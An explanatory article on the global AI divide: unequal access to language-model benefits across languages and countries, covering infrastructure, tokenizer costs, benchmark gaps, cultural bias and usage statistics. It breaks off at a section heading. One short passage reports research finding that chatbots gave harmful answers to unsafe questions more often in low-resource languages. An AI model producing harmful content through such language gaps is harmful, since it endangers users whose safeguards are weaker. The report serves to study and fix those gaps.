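# Unequal access to the benefits of language models and the global AI divide

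## The risk named in 2021 and what a person needs to benefit

A language model is a computer system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on language models, and people use them to write, translate, program, study and get advice. Many other people cannot use them, or benefit much less, because they have no internet connection or suitable device, speak a language that the models handle badly, or never had the chance to learn what the tools are good for. Researchers and international organisations call these differences, between and within countries, unequal access to the benefits of AI, or a global AI divide.

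In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sorted 21 risks into six areas and put unequal access in the sixth. They finished the work in the summer of 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The claim and its label

The sixth area, "Automation, access, and environmental harms", has four entries. In the one on access, Weidinger and colleagues wrote that differences in internet connection, language, skill and hardware make the benefits of language models "unlikely to be equally accessible" to everyone who would like to use them. They added that this inaccessibility "may perpetuate global inequities".

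The 2021 report labels each risk "observed" or "anticipated", depending on whether it had already occurred, and it labels this one observed. In the same area, it labels environmental costs observed, and inequality from automation and damage to creative work anticipated. The observed label is fair for the first claim, since people without the internet clearly cannot use an internet service. For the second claim, the entry contains no measurement, and its wording is conditional almost throughout. Weidinger and colleagues' *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), the conference version of the work, moved unequal access to the anticipated risks, apparently because of the same doubt, and called the evidence on the whole area "mixed".

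They also granted, in both versions, that almost any breakthrough technology spreads its benefits unevenly, not just language models. They kept the risk on the list because developers influence who benefits through choices such as which languages to train a model in. Developers cannot remove other barriers, such as a village's lack of electricity.

For the general trend, Weidinger and colleagues cited *Rising Income Inequality* (Jaumotte, Lall and Papageorgiou, 2013), which studied 51 countries from 1981 to 2003 and estimated that technological progress had raised income inequality more than globalisation had. They described technology as "the single biggest driver of increasing global income inequality", but the word "global" goes beyond the finding. The study sought to explain why incomes had grown more unequal inside most countries and did not measure the gap between rich countries and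 poor ones. Its data also end almost two decades before ChatGPT. By analogy, its result gives some reason to expect language models to widen gaps within Kenya or within France, but much less reason to expect a wider gap between the two countries.

### The feedback loop

The mechanism in the 2021 entry begins with the quality of the model:

1. A model makes more errors for one group than for another. The group may share a language, but it may also share a dialect or a level of schooling.
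2. Developers who build products on the model find it easier to serve people for whom it works reliably, so the other group gets fewer good applications. A developer who wants to serve that group anyway runs into the limits of the underlying model.
3. With fewer good applications, the group gains less from the technology.

This is not strictly a loop yet, because nothing in step 3 makes the next model worse for the group. An earlier entry in the same paper, on languages in which models perform poorly, covers most of the missing link. Weidinger and colleagues explained there that developers trained the large models of the time mainly on English or Mandarin Chinese because big collections of text, institutions that can afford the compute (the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI models) and commercial incentives are all more common for those two languages. A group that gains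 little from the technology will presumably spend little on it, so the incentives will be the same when developers start work on the next model.

The earlier entry also describes how the failure can stay hidden from developers, because someone who finds a chatbot clumsy in their own language may switch to English instead of complaining. The switch weakens the case for collecting data in that language, since these people are already customers. Javanese has more than 80 million speakers, yet the paper lists it among the languages for which nobody had systematically tried to create labelled training data. Researchers therefore define a low-resource language by how little digital text or other training data exists in it, however many people speak it. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, found more English than they expected in chatbot conversations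 from places whose main languages the models served badly. This gives some support to the earlier point about people switching to English.

In the 2022 version, the loop starts with access to broadband and compute. Poorer or more remote people cannot get productivity tools such as virtual assistants, wealthier people use these tools to earn more, and the income gap grows. This loop closes more easily than the first, because income buys access. It also has a different remedy. Cheap broadband would slow it, but a Javanese speaker would still get the same poor answers. Better multilingual models, which would slow the first loop, would do nothing for someone without a connection.

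Neither version considers effects that could narrow the gap. One general-purpose model serves many languages, so a company's work for English-speaking customers can also improve answers in Swahili. The claim is also relative, since a group can gain from language models and still fall further behind. Daepp and Slaughter leave open whether the technology will widen digital divides or allow poorer countries to leapfrog, and they think the outcome may depend on how well the models perform across languages. For the loop to work as Weidinger and colleagues feared, the differences in quality have to last and have to deprive people of something that matters. Nobody could have known in 2021 whether either condition would hold.

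### One user and seven conditions

A hypothetical farmer near Mbala in northern Zambia speaks Mambwe, and something is eating holes in her maize. A chatbot might well be able to tell her what it is and what she can do about it this week. To get that answer, she needs electricity, an internet connection, a device, a price she can afford, a model that supports her language, some skill, and an application that is useful for her problem.

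A person needs electricity first, to charge a phone. In 2024, 655 million people, about one in twelve worldwide, had no electricity, according to the United Nations' *Energy Compacts Annual Progress Report 2026* (2026). More than 560 million of them lived in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to Xinhua's *655 mln people worldwide still live without electricity* (2026).

More people now have mobile coverage than use the internet. According to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, 97 per cent of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network. Yet 2 billion people remain offline, and internet use is 93 per cent in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income ones. The gap between coverage and use is especially wide in Africa, where networks reach 92 per cent of people but only 28 per cent use mobile internet on their own device, according to Telecompaper's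 *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* (2026).

Much of that gap exists because people lack a device that can connect. GSMA (2026), the mobile industry's trade body, counts 3.1 billion people worldwide who live within range of mobile broadband but do not use it, and most of them own no such device. (Its total of 3.4 billion people without mobile internet is higher than ITU's 2 billion offline largely because GSMA counts people as users only if they connect on their own device, while ITU also counts someone who goes online at an internet café.) At the end of 2025, an entry-level handset cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44 per cent of a month's income, and 76 per cent in Sub-Saharan Africa.

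AI is making this worse, because data centres compete with phone makers for memory chips. GSMA reports that by early 2026 memory cost more than twice what it had two quarters before, and that the price rose by another 80 to 90 per cent in the second quarter of the year. GSMA's members sell mobile services and have an interest in cheap phones, though the price data come partly from an outside research firm. If the diagnosis is right, the AI boom is raising the price of the device that poor people would need in order to use AI. The 2021 entry pays attention to hardware but does not mention that AI could exclude people in this way.

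The farmer also has to pay for data. In the median least developed country, a basic mobile data package costs 6.1 per cent of average national income per person, about three times the 2 per cent that ITU treats as affordable. Developers usually pay for a model by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word, and the same message takes more tokens in some languages than in English. The farmer does not see this extra cost when she uses a free chatbot, but a start-up building a farming assistant in Mambwe would have to pay it.

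Weidinger and colleagues distinguished how well a model handles the language a group uses from how much information it has about the group, and a weakness in either can limit the help she gets. A model could write passable Mambwe but lack information about which seed varieties farmers plant around Mbala. She also needs enough skill to describe the damage to her maize well and to doubt a confidently worded wrong answer. Finally, she must be able to use the advice where she lives, which she can't do if it recommends a pesticide that no shop in the district sells.

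Suppose she meets six of the seven conditions. If language is the missing one, she has paid for a phone, power and data but receives an answer in English that she cannot read. If she lacks only the phone, she cannot use even an excellent Mambwe model. If each condition holds for 90 per cent of a country's population and the conditions are independent, about 48 per cent of people meet all seven (0.9 to the seventh power). If the same tenth of the population lacks everything, the share is 90 per cent, and if each condition is missing for a different tenth, it is 30 per cent. Separate statistics on each condition therefore leave the number of people who can benefit very uncertain. Reality is probably closer to the case where the same households lack several things at once, and a programme that supplies only one of them changes little for those households.

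People who lack one of these conditions can sometimes still benefit. An agricultural adviser can ask the chatbot a question on a farmer's behalf. Speech can replace reading, and Weidinger and colleagues accepted that language technology may help people who are illiterate, provided they meet the more basic conditions. Software can translate the question into English and the answer back, though some meaning is lost when a word has no good counterpart. The World Bank's *Data and AI* page describes tools that diagnose crop pests on basic smartphones or screen for disease without continuous broadband. Open-weight models make such tools easier to build because anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own hardware. A small enough model can work on a phone with no signal.

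The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) groups similar conditions under four headings: connectivity (with energy and devices), compute, context (local data and content) and competency. Compute is included because these conditions describe countries more than individuals. The farmer doesn't need her own data centre if someone else will run the model for her, but whether a whole country can safely depend on others to do this is a separate question.

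### Three levels of digital divide

Scholars of the internet studied the same problem in the 1990s and 2000s, and Daepp and Slaughter apply those scholars' terms to AI. A first-level divide is a difference in access to a technology. A second-level divide is a difference in what people do with it and how skilfully. A third-level divide is a difference in how people benefit or suffer from it. Early studies of the internet found that more educated users spent more of their time on email, news and looking things up, while less educated users spent more on social media. In Egypt, a lack of material in people's own language limited what people who had access could do online.

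In the farmer's case, electricity, signal, handset and price belong to the first level, skill to the second, and the rescued harvest to the third. Language does not fit neatly into one level, because if a model can't handle Mambwe, she may not try a chatbot at all, or she may try one but use it less well.

A wealthy and well-connected country can have a second-level divide too. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a survey of Italian-speaking adults, found that gender, age, education and income influenced who used chatbots. Among users, these traits no longer had a consistent influence, and purposeful, productive use was associated with training and skill. But access to training was itself socially unequal, and half of users had received none. This is good evidence that getting people online is not enough to close the divide. The evidence on the third level is weaker,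 because the conclusions are inferences from how people used the tools.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The 2021 claim is ultimately about the third level, which is also the hardest to measure. Researchers test models by asking them the same questions in many languages and marking the answers. Such a test could show how well a model answers a question in Mambwe about maize pests, but not whether anybody in Mbala asks such questions.

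Daepp and Slaughter sorted 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot by purpose, such as schooling, paid work or leisure. They could recognise a conversation as homework, but not tell whether the pupil learned anything. Such usage records also leave out everyone who never got online. The researchers removed users with fewer than five conversations as well, because they wanted to study people who had adopted the tool. That was sensible for their purpose, but it excluded anyone who gave up after two bad answers. The records also don't show whether people wrote in English by preference or as a last resort. Weidinger and colleagues suggested asking people how they adjust their questions to get something useful, which researchers can do in a survey but not with usage records.

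Field trials come closest to measuring the benefit itself. Experimenters could give an assistant to randomly chosen farmers and compare their harvests with those of the rest. The result would apply only to one tool, one crop and one season. It would also tend to overstate the technology's benefit if the experimenters handed out phones, paid for mobile data and trained the users, as is often practical, because those conditions are missing elsewhere.

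Only projections cover whole economies and future years, and they depend on assumptions about how fast poor countries will adopt AI and whose work it will make more valuable. A forecaster who relies on Jaumotte and colleagues, for instance, assumes that the gains from language models will spread as the gains from the technologies of 1981 to 2003 did.

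## Tests of the models: quality, cost, safety and cultural fit

Since 2021, researchers have tested dozens of models in dozens of languages. They have found that models work worse in low-resource languages, which is the first step of the feedback loop. The gap has narrowed since 2024, at least in the languages they have tested.

### Asking the same questions in many languages

In a parallel benchmark, researchers put the same questions to a model in several languages and mark the answers in the same way. If a model gets 80 per cent of a set of medical questions right in English and 50 per cent in Yoruba, the gap must come from the difference in language or from translation errors. Other designs are harder to interpret. INCLUDE, a well-known test, draws on local knowledge from each region. As Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) point out in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual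 Benchmarks Miss*, we learn little by comparing a German score on driving-licence questions with a French score on another topic.

*Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models on the same medical questions in 12 languages. The best models averaged about 77 per cent across the languages. Nearly every model did significantly worse in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu than in the questions' original language. Most of the larger languages also trailed when the original was English, but the larger languages were closer together when it was Spanish. Translation therefore probably explains part of the measured gap, but hardly all of it, since the four African languages trailed either way. Developers have since replaced many of these models, and the researchers ran GPT-5 with its reasoning set to the minimum. Reasoning seems to matter, since in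 *The Token Tax* (2025), which covers 16 African languages, the gap to English was 15 and 23 points for the two models that reason before they answer, and 25 to 40 points for the others.

The best evidence for the trend comes from *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), which had 53 models, released between May 2024 and June 2026, translate the same 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three small models compared the two English versions and scored how much of the meaning was preserved. Models judge text in low-resource languages such as Fijian unreliably, but these three only had to judge English. On a sample of 300 sentences, their average scores agreed well with those of three professional linguists (a correlation of 0.78).

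On the 50 hardest sentences, the average model scored 0.88 out of 1 in German and 0.89 in Brazilian Portuguese, but 0.29 in Fijian, 0.30 in Quechua and 0.31 in Guarani. The scores closely follow how much text each language has on the web, as the 2021 explanation would predict. Maltese is an exception, scoring about 0.74 despite having very little web text. Burkert and colleagues suggest that its status as an official language of the European Union has brought it carefully translated documents and steady investment. If they are right, governments can improve how well models perform in a language without waiting for more text in it to appear on the web.

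From the oldest models to the newest, the average score for the ten low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the high-resource average rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The gap shrank by almost a third, from 0.49 to 0.34. This is partly because German had little room left to improve on this scale, but the low-resource gain is still large, and the best recent models score about 0.74 on those languages. Higher-scoring models also tend to cost more to run (rank correlation 0.71), so people who can only afford a cheap model may have to wait for the improvement.

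### What translated tests miss

Skorobogat and colleagues doubt that the usual multilingual tests measure language ability. They tested three open-weight models, each with and without a reasoning mode, and compared their scores on a translated mathematics competition and on INCLUDE with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The correlations were slightly negative (−0.09 and −0.26), but the scores closely matched the pattern of the same models' results on similar tests in English. The researchers also examined one model's mistakes and found mostly mathematical and factual errors, with few misunderstood questions.

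A model can answer a multiple-choice question in Swahili without being able to write a clear paragraph in the language. Round-trip translation requires writing, and its scores correlated almost perfectly with user ratings (0.94). But the correlations are weak evidence about Swahili, because they rest on only six model versions and on ratings in seven languages with plenty of data, such as French and Japanese. More directly, open models in the same study scored above 88 out of 100 on translation through high-resource languages and below 50 through low-resource ones. Translators generally want a human to review anything that scores under 80.

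Round-trip translation tests can miss mistakes, because an error on the way out can cancel an error on the way back. Every sentence in M-GATE also starts in English. More generally, a question about American medical practice is still about American medical practice after translation into Zulu. Translated tests mainly measure how well a model handles a language, so a model could do well on all of them and still have no information about the maize varieties around Mbala.

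### The token premium

Before a model can read a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. Most developers build the tokenizer by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text, as its first tokens. It finds the pair of tokens that most often appears side by side in a large sample of text, merges the pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full, typically at 100,000 tokens or more. If the sample is mostly English, most merges join pieces of English text, and common English words become single tokens. A script that is rare in the sample gets few merges, so its words stay split into small pieces. Hindi text also starts as more pieces, because each character takes three bytes, compared with one for an English letter.

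More balanced data would not fully solve this. Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, trained tokenizers on the same content in different scripts and still got unequal results. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* compares about 7,000 tokenizers, each trained on a single language, and traces the differences partly to vocabulary size and the rules for splitting text before merging begins.

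The token premium of a language is the number of tokens a text needs in that language divided by the number its English translation needs. Suppose a leaflet on maize pests takes 2,000 tokens in English, and the premium is 3:

- The leaflet takes 6,000 tokens in the other language. At a price of $1 per million tokens, the model reads it for 0.6 cents instead of 0.2.
- A model that can handle 120,000 tokens at once has room for 60 such leaflets in English and 20 in the other language.
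- An answer of the same content takes about three times as long to write, because the model produces one token after another.

The premium applies only to text in the user's language. If the developer adds 2,000 tokens of fixed instructions in English, the total is 8,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 for an English-speaking user, so the input costs twice as much instead of three times as much.

In 2023, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Ahia and colleagues found that languages with their own scripts, such as Telugu and Georgian, needed up to five times as many tokens on ChatGPT's tokenizer. ChatGPT could then handle only 4,096 tokens at a time. In one test of summarising news articles, this limit left no room for even one worked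 example with most Telugu or Amharic articles, though such examples improved results in most other languages.

Newer tokenizers are much better for most large languages. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) counted tokens in 2,009 professionally translated sentences. The table gives some of the premiums they found for GPT-4, GPT-4o (whose tokenizer GPT-5 also uses) and a model from the Indian company Sarvam AI.

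| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Malayalam | 8.94 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki script) | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

The Santali premium rose between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, while the Hindi premium fell by two thirds. Sarvam's figures show that this is not inevitable. Many Indians also type in Latin letters, and informal Hindi typed this way and mixed with English has a premium of only 1.28 on GPT-4o.

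Arimbur and colleagues also estimated the monthly bill for a hypothetical customer-service bot that holds 100,000 chats. At their exchange rate, GPT-4o would cost about $600 in English, $1,090 in Marathi and $3,000 in Odia. The larger Sarvam-105B would cost about $38 in English and $54 in Odia. The choice of model therefore matters far more than the language premium, provided the cheaper model answers well enough, which they did not test. They have an interest in the results because they are developing their own tokenizer, but anyone can repeat the token counts.

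*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compared 11 tokenizers on African languages. It measures the premium as a ratio of tokens per word, which overstates the extra cost for languages such as Zulu, where one word can express what takes several in English. Comparisons within one language don't have this problem. Amharic takes 9.0 tokens per word on GPT-5's tokenizer and 3.0 on that of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) warns that people who run open-weight models offline to save money may face higher premiums. Its example is Bengali, which has a premium of about 4.5 on two such models and 1.56 on GPT-4o. Gemma 4's result for Amharic suggests that whether people face higher premiums depends on which open-weight model they choose.

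Evidence is mixed on whether people who pay more also get worse answers. *The Token Tax* links more tokens per word to lower accuracy, although only about half of its comparisons were statistically significant. Somide found no correlation between the premium and accuracy across 15 African languages on GPT-4o. Wolof had a low premium (1.5) and an average accuracy of 37 per cent, while Amharic had a premium of 7.4 and an accuracy of 59 per cent. Fifteen languages are too few to rule out a link, but Somide offers a plausible explanation, which is that the premium depends mostly on the script and accuracy mostly on how much text the model learned from. If so, a better tokenizer would make Wolof cheaper to use without making the answers much better.

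### Safeguards in other languages

Developers train chatbots to decline dangerous requests and to answer sensitive questions with care, but this training only partly carries over to other languages. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng and colleagues (2023) put the same unsafe questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4 in several languages and got harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. This result applies to people who ask in their own language without trying to bypass the safeguards. Someone who asks about a medicine in Bengali may therefore get a less accurate answer and less protection from a harmful one.

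OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the factor of three may well be out of date. Researchers study safety in languages other than English so little that it is hard to know, and hard for developers to fix the weaknesses. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024. They found that the field concentrates on English, that this focus is growing, and that even other languages with plenty of data get little attention.

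### Cultural fit

A model can write a language well and still give answers that reflect the values of people elsewhere. Researchers usually measure this by giving a model questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, trust and politics, and checking which country's answers the model's are closest to. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao and colleagues, 2024) tested five OpenAI models this way, and the answers of all five were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models to answer as a person from a given country brought their answers closer to that country's survey results for 71 to 81 per cent of countries.

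A model may not have stable opinions for a survey to measure. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that models' answers changed a great deal when the survey questions were presented in a different format. They also found that a model's closeness to a culture on some issues did not predict its closeness on others. A single survey score is therefore poor evidence of how a chatbot will treat a user in Lagos.

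Writing experiments measure how models affect people's own text. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles*, asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about cultural topics, with and without suggestions from a model. The suggestions saved the Americans more effort than the Indians and moved the Indians' writing towards Western styles. This is better evidence than any survey score because it shows two groups gaining unequally from the same tool. A model that was better at Hindi would not have helped, because the participants wrote in English. However, the experiment was small and covered only two countries.

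### The languages that nobody tests

M-GATE's 30 languages all have a settled written standard, and most of the world's languages have much less support. In *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026) counted the models for each of 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every language has the same number of models and approaches 1 if one language has nearly all of them. It was 0.910 for all models and 0.966 for monolingual models. Nigerian Pidgin, with about 85 million speakers, had ten models. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million.

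Occhini and colleagues conclude that the divide is widening, based on the number of models listed for each language. This is compatible with M-GATE's results, which measure the quality of answers, because the number of models can become more unequal while quality becomes more equal. As Occhini and colleagues note, a listed model shows that somebody made an effort for a language, but it may not work well. English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, and few of those can have made much difference to people who write in English. One good multilingual model can help Igbo speakers more than a hundred poor ones. For the languages M-GATE covers, its scores are the better guide to what users get.

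Thousands of other languages have no scores. Occhini and colleagues also searched the research literature for benchmarks, and found that a language ranked below about 196th by number of models is more likely than not to have none. Their search will have missed some benchmarks, but a language like Mambwe could easily fall further behind without anyone noticing. They also list 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, that have fewer than three models or other language technologies but enough text, recordings or documentation to build on.

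### National and regional models

Several governments and regional groups have responded by building their own models. These could be worth having for many reasons, but if the aim is better answers, they have to beat the general models that people in the region can already use.

Few published results make that comparison. Recent versions of SEA-LION, from the government-backed programme AI Singapore, are Google and Alibaba models trained further on South-East Asian languages, so SEA-LION can improve on those models but also depends on them. Apertus (2025), from Swiss public universities, was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. Its developers report that it rivals or beats other open-weight models on multilingual tests, but this doesn't show how it compares with the strongest closed models. Nor do the results for InkubaLM (2024), a very small model for five African languages from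 the South African company Lelapa AI. It beat many larger models at recognising sentiment but only matched them on other tasks. None of the 13 developers in M-GATE is a national or regional project.

Latam-GPT, led by Chile's national AI centre, has little room to improve on general models in Spanish and Portuguese, which they already handle about as well as German. It could still have better information about the region, which a translation test would not measure. The large gaps in language performance in Latin America are in Quechua and Guarani.

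Extra training helps small models. Yang and colleagues trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical text in 12 languages and raised their performance by nearly 40 per cent on average, and more than threefold in the best low-resource case. But these models started with low scores, and a very low score can still be poor after it has tripled.

So far, the case for these models is stronger on price than on quality. Sarvam's tokenizer makes Odia far cheaper to process, and a small model can run without an internet connection. But their quality still has to catch up with that of general models, which have been improving quickly in the same languages. The Maltese result suggests that a government that mainly wants better answers might do more by funding and publishing good text and tests in its languages, because every developer could then use them.

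## Usage records, surveys, trials and projections: who uses AI and what they gain

Few poor countries have good surveys of AI use, so the most widely quoted figures are Microsoft's estimates, which are based mainly on what people do on Windows computers.

### How Microsoft estimates use

Microsoft's AI diffusion rate is its estimate of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe the calculation:

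1. They take Windows users who share diagnostic data with Microsoft and work out what share of them visit any of 19 AI services, such as ChatGPT or DeepSeek. They leave out people with less than 90 minutes of recorded use a month.
2. They multiply this share by an index of how many people have a computer or tablet. The index runs from 0.1 in the country with the fewest devices per person to 1 in the countries with the most.
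3. They scale the result up for phones, using each country's general ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, and subtract an estimate of the people who use AI on both.

Suppose 40 per cent of a country's Windows users use AI and its device index is 0.3. The desktop share is then 12 per cent. If mobile traffic equals desktop traffic, phones add another 12 per cent, and subtracting the overlap gives an estimate of 22.6 per cent. If mobile traffic is twice desktop traffic, the estimate is 33.1 per cent. So where most people go online by phone, the estimate depends heavily on the ratio of mobile to desktop traffic, which does not measure AI use. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions about phones are hard to validate.

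Data on AI use are scarcest in the countries where unequal access matters most. Ghana, Mali and Niger all have a rate of 8.71 per cent in the 2025 paper because Microsoft had too little data on each and gave them all a regional average. Dividing Burundi's regional average by its very small online population gives the strange result that 55 per cent of Burundians with internet access use AI, compared with 45 per cent in France. In parts of Europe, most users decline to share data, so Microsoft blends the national figure with the world average. This probably understates AI use in some high-use countries.

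### A gap in points and a gap in ratio

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) both found that the digital divide was widening. The latest figures, for the second quarter of 2026, came out in September. They appear in the table as reported by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). The table's last column is the northern rate divided by the southern rate.

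| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap has clearly widened in percentage points: for every 100 people of working age, the North gained about six users over the period and the South about three. Microsoft is using this measure when it describes adoption in the North as growing about twice as fast. In relative terms, use grew at similar rates, by 26 per cent in the North and 24 per cent in the South. The ratio of the North's rate of use to the South's rose from 1.75 to 1.78, which is too small a change to mean much given how rough the estimates are.

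The gap in points is more useful for counting how many people are missing out, and the ratio is more useful for judging whether the South is falling behind in relative terms. We would also expect the gap in points to widen early on if the South were following the same path as the North but had started later, because a new technology usually spreads slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as it runs out of new users. The delay would still do harm. If the South keeps adding about three points a year, it will reach the North's early 2025 rate in the second half of 2028, more than three years after the North did.

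Countries also differ widely within these averages. In the second quarter of 2026 the rate was 73.3 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and 13.4 per cent in Thailand. But Thailand is catching up quickly in relative terms, and by March 2026 its rate was 36 per cent higher than in the first half of 2025. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, ranked only 21st in early 2026.

Much of the gap in AI use seems to come from unequal internet access. In the 2025 estimates, 12 per cent of working-age people in Zambia used AI, but 34 per cent of those with internet access did. Across the 15 countries with the lowest internet use and enough data of their own, an average of 23 per cent of people online used AI, slightly above the 20 per cent elsewhere. Misra and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is access, not lack of demand. They may be right, but Zambians already online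 are probably richer and better educated than those who would come next, so connecting everyone would not triple use. The device index also has a minimum of 0.1, which raises the estimates for countries with very few computers.

Microsoft's 2026 figures put the rate of AI use in the first quarter at 15.4 per cent in the South, 12.1 points below the North. They put the share of people with basic digital skills at 48.2 per cent in the South and 70.1 per cent in the North. As a rough estimate, if the South had as many AI users per skilled person as the North, its rate would have been about 19 per cent, closing 3.5 points of the gap. The rest of the gap is associated with differences in electricity, internet access and skills, which a better chatbot would do little to change.

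### Claude use and national income

Anthropic can observe only the use of Claude. Its usage index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. Denmark's index is 2.1, so its share of use is about twice its share of that population. In a sample of a million conversations from November 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that countries with 1 per cent more income per head tended to have 0.7 per cent more use per head. On that pattern, a country with twice the income per head would have about 1.6 times the use per head, and one with ten times the income would have about five times the use. Since August, use had become more even across American states, but Anthropic found no sign that it had become more or less even across countries.

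The *Financial Times* reported these results under a headline warning that rich countries' greater use of AI could deepen inequality. An economics blog post, *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), objected that Anthropic had measured no effect on wages, output or growth. Low use of Claude may also just mean that people prefer ChatGPT. The post splits the countries into three income groups and drops the Seychelles, where traffic routed from elsewhere had probably inflated the figures. With those changes, income explains only about 17 per cent of the variation in use among middle-income countries.

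This last argument is weaker than it looks. Income will nearly always explain less within a group of countries chosen for having similar incomes, just as height predicts skill less well among professional basketball players. Claude use is still much higher in rich countries than in poor ones. But the objection to the headline is correct, because a difference in use doesn't establish a difference in living standards. The post also compares growth between August and November. The median increase was 26 per cent in high-income countries, 22 per cent in low-income ones and 14 per cent in middle-income ones, which doesn't fit the idea that the poorest countries are simply falling behind.

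Anthropic and Microsoft both sell AI, and a ranking that shows a country slipping also gives the country a reason to buy more. Anthropic publishes enough data for outsiders to redo its analysis, as the blog post did. Microsoft publishes its country estimates, but outsiders can't check the Windows computer records they are based on.

### Does language hold back use?

*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's estimates to compare AI use in countries whose dominant language is low-resource with use elsewhere. In 2025, 9.9 per cent of working-age people used AI in the low-resource-language countries, compared with 21.3 per cent in the others. Most of this difference reflects poverty. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, the estimated shortfall was 2.1 percentage points, or about 20 per cent of use in the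 low-resource-language countries.

The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 to 38 per cent. Two of the three alternative methods gave slightly smaller effects, with intervals that just included zero. The analysis did not adjust for schooling or literacy, so some of the apparent effect of language may be due to education.

The labels are also inconsistent. French is the official language of both Benin and Côte d'Ivoire, and many people in each speak something else at home, yet Benin counts as a high-resource country and Côte d'Ivoire as a low-resource one. Burkina Faso counts as low-resource, but Microsoft assigns it the same regional rate of use as Benin, so comparing the two cannot reveal an effect of language. Such errors could hide a real effect as easily as create a false one. There are other reasons to think a language barrier is likely, but 20 per cent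 is only a rough guess at its size. Misra and colleagues also found no significant change in the shortfall from 2024 to 2025.

Conversation records show more directly how language affects people who already use a chatbot. In Bing Copilot data from 2024, Daepp and Slaughter found that people in Africa and Asia used English more than the number of English speakers there would suggest, while people in Europe and the Americas used it less. Few people wrote in languages where models scored below about 65 per cent on a standard test. Above that level, use rose with the score. The five African languages that had test scores averaged 41 per cent and were almost absent from the conversations.

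If there is a threshold like this, small improvements in a language that a model handles poorly will attract few users until the model becomes good enough, and then use could rise quickly. This may have happened in South Korea, where the share of people using AI rose from 25.9 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 37.1 per cent in early 2026, after OpenAI's models had improved from 16 to 100 on a Korean university entrance test. But Microsoft also credits government policy and a craze for AI-generated cartoon portraits, and it's hard to separate the three. South Korea is also rich and has widespread internet access, so fewer people could take advantage of a similar improvement in Yoruba.

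### Homework in poor countries, leisure in rich ones

Daepp and Slaughter also found that schooling was the main purpose for most users in two thirds of countries. It was more common in poorer countries (a rank correlation with income of −0.64), while leisure was more common in richer ones (0.69). In early studies of the internet, by contrast, disadvantaged people spent more of their time online on entertainment. A year later, Anthropic's own data also showed more coursework use in poorer countries, so the pattern probably isn't specific to Copilot.

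The high share of homework in chatbot use in poor countries could mean that people there are using AI to make up for a shortage of teachers and books. It could also mean that students are usually the first to try a chatbot, in which case the share will fall as other people join. The two companies' data conflict on paid work, which makes up a larger share of use in poorer countries on Copilot but in richer countries on Claude. Daepp and Slaughter suggest this may be because workers in rich countries pay for better tools and leave the free Copilot to students.

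### Gender, age and education

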